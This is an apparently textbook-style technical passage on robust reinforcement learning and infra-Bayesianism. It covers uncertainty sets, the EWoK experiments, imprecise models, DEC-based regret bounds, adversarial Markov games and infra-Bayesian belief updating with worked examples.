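The first test of EWoK used a grid with a cliff along one edge. In the unaltered grid, an agent walking beside the cliff slips towards it 4% of the time. A direct calculation shows that the uncertainty set allows this probability to rise to about 31%. The best policy for the unaltered grid follows the cliff edge, while the best robust policy keeps away from it. Q-learning with EWoK learned a policy close to the robust one.

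They then trained agents on pole balancing and on three tasks with a simulated walking robot, and tested them with altered physics. The pole was 0.5 units long in training and 0.25 to 5 in testing. Gravity was 9.8 in training and 0.1 to 30 in testing. The walker's thigh was 0.225 units long in training and 0.1 to 0.5 in testing. For each setting, they did 5 to 40 training runs, depending on the learning algorithm, with 30 test episodes per run.

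Agents trained with EWoK generally lost less performance under these changes than agents trained with the same algorithm alone. On pole balancing, they also did better than agents trained on many random variations of the feature being tested, even though the EWoK agents were not trained on those variations. On the walker, EWoK increased training time from about five hours to six with one algorithm, and from about six to seven with another.

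EWoK's robust agents scored lower than ordinary ones on the running task when the physics stayed the same. The method also needs several next states drawn from the same situation. A simulator can provide these, but a physical robot cannot go back and take the same step ten times.

### What if the truth is outside the set?

A robust plan's guarantees don't cover environments outside its uncertainty set. Critics argue that this set is just another environment class, and the engineer can be wrong about it too.

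However, Wang, Si and colleagues show that for rectangular sets in which nature chooses separately for each state and action, the best guarantee is the same whether nature fixes its choices forever, changes them over time or bases them on the entire history. These choices can also depend on the agent's policy. The guarantee therefore extends to environments that drift, hide part of their state or respond to the policy, as long as the probabilities of the next state, given the history, always stay within the set.

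When the environment departs far from the MDP, such a set must be so wide that its guarantee is of little use. In the X/Y example of state aliasing, the set must include the possibility that both actions give no reward, so the guarantee is 0, although choosing between them by coin toss at every step earns 5. In Newcomb's problem, a set that allows the opaque box to be full or empty makes two-boxing the robust choice. The resulting guarantee of 5 is correct, but one-boxing would earn 10.

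EWoK's results offer some reassurance about smaller errors. It helped when gravity or the length of a pole changed, even though such changes do not fit the kind of set that its theorem assumes. This evidence comes from only a few simulated tasks, with no theoretical guarantee.

### Does a wide set make the agent timid?

Widening the set until it is certain to contain the true MDP creates the opposite problem, which is too much caution. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks down in the simulator, but the set allows a permanent breakdown with some probability per step. As in Lobel and Parr's example, with γ = 0.99 a probability of 1% cuts the value from 100 to 50.3. If the set allows probabilities up to 10%, the guaranteed value is only 9.2. A robust agent would then switch the machine off for a certain 0.1 per step, which is worth 10, even if the machine is perfectly reliable.

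Defenders of robust planning reply that the fault lies in the set, which should allow only realistic changes. Weaker forms of rectangularity help, as does more data from the real environment, which narrows the margins. In EWoK, the corresponding choice is κ, and the EWoK paper reports that setting it too small can produce overly cautious policies.

Suilen and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to put a probability distribution over the possible MDPs and look for a policy that does well in, say, 99% of cases. For a drone, the distribution could be estimated from past weather records. The drone then doesn't have to plan every flight around very rare conditions, but it has no guarantee in the remaining 1% of cases, and the approach depends on future weather resembling the past. An agent could also start with several candidate sets, some narrow and some wide, and learn from experience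 which is correct.

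## Can an agent learn from models that describe only part of the world?

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory whose central idea is learning which of many candidate sets hold. They wanted guarantees for worlds too complex for the agent to model.

In most earlier sections, a hypothesis was a complete environment, which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. If the world is more complex than the agent, all such hypotheses are false, but a simple statement about the world can still be true. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel, writing as Diffractor) gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. Even if no program can compute the other bits, an agent could still learn to predict half of the sequence.

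In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a normalized version of AIXI's mixture also learns to predict the zeros in this example, whatever the other bits are. The result needed a proof because the mixture may contain no environment that matches the whole sequence. They left open what happens if the regular bits are random, with a fixed probability of being 0. Infra-Bayesianism instead treats the regularity itself as a hypothesis.

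### Models with gaps

An *imprecise model* M assigns each action a set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes, without specifying which one applies. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. The model is true if, after every history, the real distribution for each action lies in that action's set. The real distribution can vary within the set from step to step and depend on everything the agent has done.

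For example, a model might specify that the left lever of a machine pays 1 with probability at least 0.6, whatever has happened before, and specify nothing about the right lever. The left lever's set is then the interval from 0.6 to 1, and the right lever's is from 0 to 1. The agent does not assign probabilities to the values inside an interval. This kind of ignorance is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds.

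The distinction matters most when someone else controls the unknown part. Suppose a quizmaster has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks one of them. A player who bets wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who treats the choice of question as irrelevant expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But a quizmaster who knows the answers and can foresee the player's bets will ask a question the player gets wrong whenever there is one. This happens three times in four, so the player loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the choice of question allows for this case and declines to bet. A Bayesian could learn to decline, but only if its prior included quizmasters of this kind.

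An agent with an imprecise model judges each action by its worst-case expected reward:

f(M, a) = min over p in M(a) of E[r]

For the two levers, this is 0.6 for the left and 0 for the right. The best worst case, here 0.6, is the *maximin value* of the model. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this value, in the least favourable environment that the model allows:

Regret(π, M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of [T · max f(M, a) − expected reward of π over T rounds]

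Several models can be true at once. If the left lever always pays 1 with probability at least 0.6, and the right lever with probability at least 0.7, then each of these bounds is a true model, and so is "anything can happen". An agent with low regret on every model in its class must earn about 0.7 per round, the most that any of these true models guarantees. If the right lever pays with probability 0.9 and the class includes the model "right pays with probability at least 0.9", the agent must earn about 0.9 per round.

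An agent choosing between levers only needs to favour the one with the best average reward so far and try the others less and less often. Suppose the left lever is guaranteed to give a reward of at least 0.6, and the right lever gives a reward every time for a million pulls and then stops. The agent stays with the right lever until that lever's average falls below the left one's, then switches. Its overall average therefore stays at about 0.6 or above, even though it never learns what controls the right lever.

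Imprecise models would also have helped the Thompson sampler that had only two hypotheses about a lever's probability, 0.2 and 0.7. The true probability was 0.48, and the sampler became certain of 0.7. If its hypotheses had been "at least 0.2" and "at least 0.7", the data would have refuted the second but not the first. The agent would then have chosen the other lever, which pays 0.65.

The same idea lets an agent use fewer states. Suppose a robot groups the million states of its world into ten rooms. It gets from the hall to the kitchen with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on details it ignores. No ordinary MDP with ten states describes this exactly, but an imprecise one that allows the whole interval does. According to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a plan based on this coarse model has a performance guarantee in the full MDP. The guarantee uses the lowest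 probability, 0.7, so it is weaker than the one a detailed model could give.

### What should the agent compete with?

Theorists who study adversaries often compare the agent with the best single policy in hindsight. This standard can be impossible to meet in tasks with several steps.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a simple example. In each episode, an agent and an opponent choose 0 or 1 at each of H steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if their last choices match. The opponent tosses a coin for every choice, so no agent can average more than 1/2. With twenty steps, the opponent's first nineteen choices can form 524,288 different sequences, so most sequences that appear in 200,000 episodes will appear only once. A policy chosen afterwards to match the choice that followed each sequence would have won at least three-quarters of the episodes. Every agent's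 regret is therefore at least a quarter of the number of episodes, for up to 2^(H−2) episodes, which is about 262,000 when H is 20.

The hindsight policy is only a record of the coin tosses. The maximin value of the game is 1/2, and an agent that guesses at random has no regret relative to that value.

The difficulty does not depend on comparing the agent with policies that have long memories. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved a similar result when the benchmark includes only policies that look at the current state and step. If the agent cannot see the opponent's actions, its regret over K episodes can be at least of order

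min{√(2^H · K), K}

The example is a version of the hidden-path problem with only two states at each step. Before each episode, the opponent randomly chooses which of the two lies on the path. The agent therefore can't tell from the states it passes through whether it is on the right path, as it could in a fixed MDP this small, and it learns only from the reward at the end. With twenty steps, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about a million episodes.

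Foster and colleagues explained the difficulty more generally in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022). They proved that hindsight regret against an adversary depends on the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) of a larger class containing every mixture of the original environments. If an adversary picks a bandit at random in each round, the agent in effect faces another bandit, so the mixtures add nothing new. But if the adversary picks an MDP at random in each episode, the MDP's identity is a hidden state. For finite MDPs, the larger class has an exponentially larger DEC than the original.

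Tian and colleagues therefore measured regret against the maximin value and achieved a rate of K^(2/3). This standard is weaker because the best response to a careless opponent may earn far more than the maximin value.

### Measuring how hard partial models are to learn

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for levers whose outcome sets depend on unknown parameters in a linear way. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to general classes of imprecise models by adapting the DEC. One form of their coefficient is

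DEC_γ(𝓜) = max over M̄, min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of [max f(M, a) − E[f(M̄, a)] − γ · E[D²(M̄(a), M(a))]]

M̄ is what the agent currently expects, which we can take to be a single distribution for each action. The agent draws its action from p. The first two terms compare the reward M guarantees with the reward the agent expects. D is the Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from M̄(a) to the nearest member of M(a).

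This distance is zero whenever the agent's expectation lies inside the model's set. If the agent expects a lever to give a reward 80% of the time, its observations cannot refute a model in which the lever does so at least 60% of the time. This does no harm, because the agent also expects more reward than the model guarantees.

For a finite class of models, Appel and Kosoy's results give a regret bound of

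2 · [T · DEC_γ(𝓜) + γ · ln(2|𝓜|T)]

plus a term of order √T, ignoring logarithms. As in the bound for ordinary environments, the number of models appears only inside a logarithm. With a thousand models and a million rounds, that logarithm is about 21.

The agent also has to produce the expectations M̄, which it does by simulating a prediction market. Each model has a bettor that bets against the market's predictions when they fall outside the model's set. The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the predictions kept conflicting with a true model, that model's bettor would keep winning until it had more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The predictions must therefore come to agree with every true model.

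Predictions can agree with a true model and still lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose a true model puts a lever's reward at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The predictions are consistent with the model, but the agent expects too much from the lever and may neglect a better one. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, which makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards.

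The upper and lower bounds together determine which classes an agent can learn with regret of order T^q for some q below 1. The answer depends on the smallest value of DEC_γ + γε² over all γ, counting DEC_γ as zero if it is negative. If this value shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε as ε goes to zero, and the prediction errors grow slowly enough, an agent can achieve such regret. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can. The bounds can differ on the exact rate. For example, when the value shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2).

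Kosoy's earlier bound for the linear bandits has a factor of Z², where Z is the number of unknown parameters. The new theory reduces this factor to Z, which makes the bound twenty times smaller when there are twenty parameters.

### Robust MDPs learned from experience

In an episodic robust MDP, nature chooses each next-state distribution from a set that the agent does not know at the start. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy achieve regret of order

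H√(S³AT)

apart from logarithms. The best earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. Part of this advantage comes from a difference in units, because the rewards in an episode can add up to H in the older work and only to about 1 in the newer. On a common scale, the threshold is S⁷A. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the first formula gives 40 episodes and the second gives 40 million.

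The proof shows how little a model must specify to be useful. It replaces each robust MDP with a simpler model that has one recommended action for each state and step. The simpler model requires only that, after this action, the reward plus a score for the next state be at least a certain number on average, and it places no constraints on the other actions. If the original model is true, so is its replacement, and an agent with low regret on the replacement also has low regret on the original.

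The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √T rate. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm achieves that rate for zero-sum games, but it needs to see the opponent's actions. To use it, a robot that learns among people would need to see which of its possible distributions nature had picked.

Ratliff and colleagues (2026) introduced a less pessimistic benchmark, the *empirical Nash value*, in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. It is calculated by assuming that in each state the opponent will play in one of the ways it actually played during the run. If the opponent never changes its strategy, this equals the value of the best response. Regret over K episodes is then of order √K, but it can still reach K^(2/3) if the opponent keeps changing.

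Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, brought the worst case down to

H^(3/2) · S√(AK)

where S now counts the states at all steps together. They explain why earlier algorithms were slower. Suppose that reaching a certain state costs nothing for 990,000 episodes and then costs 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average cost recorded for that state never rises above 1%, so the agent's choices at earlier steps hardly take the change into account. An agent that forgets old data faster has noisier estimates. The new algorithm instead weighs complete tables of predicted costs for all the states. With ten states, five steps and a thousand episodes, there can be about 10³⁷ tables, so this algorithm is impractical too.

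The two √K results assume different opponents. Appel and Kosoy let the opponent respond to the action the agent has just taken, while Liu, Luo and colleagues have both choose at the same time. In a game where the agent earns 1 for matching the opponent's bit and 0 otherwise, an opponent that moves second can hold the agent to 0, but one that moves at the same time can only hold it to an average of 1/2. Appel and Kosoy's guarantee therefore holds against a stronger opponent, but the reward it guarantees can be lower.

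### Remembering what would have happened

An agent that plans for the worst case also needs a way to update its beliefs. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, can make the agent abandon a good plan. In an example from Diffractor, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in.

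| Environment | If the coin shows heads | If the coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | "heads" pays 1, "tails" pays 0 | "tails" pays 1, "heads" pays 0 |
| Reverse heads | "tails" pays 1, "heads" pays 0 | either answer pays 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent compares complete plans. Always saying "tails" earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the side the coin shows earns 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so it guarantees only 0.25. Always saying "tails" is the best plan that does not randomize.

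Now the coin shows heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent as uncertain as before. Each answer earns a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0, and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the branch that the observation ruled out. Under its plan, the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had shown tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to the plan's average reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. If we add these amounts back, saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75 in the two environments, and saying "heads" is worth 1 and 0.25. The worst cases are again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

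In the general rule, each member of the belief set is a weighted distribution μ and a number b, which starts at zero. After an observation, the agent removes from μ every history that the observation rules out and adds the expected reward from those histories to b. It then rescales the whole set. When the set has one member, b adds the same amount to every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. When it has several, b can determine which member is the worst case.

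The agent's beliefs therefore depend on its rewards and on what it would have done in situations that never arose. Two agents with the same observations but different plans can form different beliefs.

### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. To keep the calculations manageable, it stores only the corners of each belief set, since a worst case can always be found at a corner. They checked the agent by giving it a single distribution as its belief and running it on four two-lever bandits, where its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

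In the first test of Knightian uncertainty, the probability that a lever gives a reward could change before every pull. It stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent started out certain that each probability was at a particular end of its range. One that was certain of 0.7 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second pulled the first, and could end up with an average of 0.3. At worst, always pulling the first lever has a regret of 0.5 per pull, compared with 0.3 for always pulling the second.

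This comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent, because few Bayesians would start out certain of one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over that region would also choose the second lever. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this test and would stay with the second lever even if the first always paid more, so its regret can grow linearly. A learner of the kind Appel and Kosoy describe, if given a further model such as "the first lever pays at least 0.6", would switch to the first lever for as long as it kept paying that much.

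The second test was Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box behind. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the average reward is

10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

The expected reward rises with p, the probability of one-boxing, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p below that. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 on average, compared with 2 for always two-boxing. The agent chose the better policy on both sides of the threshold, with rewards averaged over 1,000 episodes. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown worst case to guard against. Any agent that scored whole policies using the same information would do as well.

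Infra-Bayesianism can also represent such a predictor using only ordinary environments that don't respond to the policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of the problem, one-boxing earns 10 if the box is full, and two-boxing earns 5 if it is empty. This can be represented by two environments, one with a full box and a fixed prediction of one-boxing, and the other with an empty box and a fixed prediction of two-boxing. In either environment, an agent that proves the prediction wrong receives an enormous reward, which Diffractor calls Nirvana. The agent judges each policy by the environment where it earns the least, which is always the one whose prediction is correct, so one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 5. If the Nirvana reward is infinite, this method works only for deterministic policies.

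Aryal and colleagues' last test did involve learning. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the lever that gave 1 more often also had a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which lever gave 1 more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky. The table includes the Bayesian agents that always took the action that looked best.

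| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's, because it avoided the better lever on almost every pull.

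The regret figures are consistent with 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the risky lever. If so, a Bayesian that had worked out which lever paid more often would avoid that lever if it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. Its prior of 1% was below this fairly low threshold, so it took the risk. When most worlds are safe, the Bayesian's lower regret in them also outweighs its occasional disasters. Its average regret over all runs is roughly 7, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

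These problems have no states that the agent's actions can change, and they have few possible outcomes and hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret is still linear. The experiments don't test the √T guarantees, because those guarantees apply to algorithms that nobody can run on large problems.

### When the world is kinder than the models

Critics find the worst-case standard too pessimistic. Learning from many models partly addresses this, since the agent must match the best guarantee that any true model provides. But if the world allows more reward than any true model guarantees, the agent can miss the extra reward without incurring any regret.

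Suppose a day of good weather is worth 10 to an agent, a day of bad weather is worth 0, and touching a hot stove is worth -1. Each model gives a range for the daily probability of good weather. The agent touches the stove every day as long as the weather has strictly alternated between good and bad since the first day. Once that pattern breaks, it never touches the stove again.

This absurd policy has low regret on every model, even though the agent burns its hand every day if the weather really does alternate. If a model guarantees good weather with a probability above 0.4, strict alternation is unlikely to last. If the probability is 0.4 or less, the model guarantees the agent at most 4 per day, and the agent already gets that much during the alternation, since it gets 5 from the weather and loses 1 to the stove.

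Adding the model "every second day is good" solves this case. The guarantee rises to 5 per day, so a policy that earns 4 now has linear regret. Defenders of the theory also reply that a sensible algorithm would follow the best policy for some model that fits its data, so it would have no reason to touch the stove. That may be true of particular algorithms, but the regret bound alone does not ensure it. Guarantees over ordinary environment classes have a similar gap, since they do not constrain how an agent behaves on sequences that are very unlikely under every environment in the class.

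### Which partial models?

The stove example suggests that the class of models should cover most of the regularities that matter in the agent's world, but the theory does not specify which regularities these are. A larger class needs only a little more data, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size, but the computation it requires quickly becomes a problem.

Some useful regularities are also hard to state in a testable form. One might want to model only that "the weather is good at least 30% of the time in the long run". To be testable, the model has to specify a period, such as at least 30 good days in every 100. Suppose that good and bad spells alternate, starting with a good one, and each lasts twice as long as the one before, so they last 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on. The overall share of good days never settles, but it stays at about a third or more. Even so, the eighth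 spell brings 128 bad days in a row, which refutes the model, and specifying a longer period would only delay the failure until a later spell.

A model can also be true but too vague to be useful. The model "anything can happen" is true of every world but guarantees nothing. If it is the only true model in the class, the regret bound still holds, but the agent may earn no reward.

### Traps remain

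Irreversible mistakes are still a problem with imprecise models. An ordinary environment is an imprecise model whose sets each contain one distribution, so no agent can be guaranteed low regret in both environments of the two-door example, X and Y. The episodic bounds avoid this problem because the agent starts again in each episode. For finite models without episodes, a low-regret guarantee is possible if the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever nature does within the limits of the model. This condition is stricter than the one for an ordinary MDP, where the agent faces no opponent.

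The agent could instead combine X and Y into a single imprecise model that allows hell behind either door. If nature can respond to the agent's choice, it puts hell behind whichever door the agent takes. The maximin value is then 0 and every policy has zero regret, but the agent is no more likely to reach heaven.
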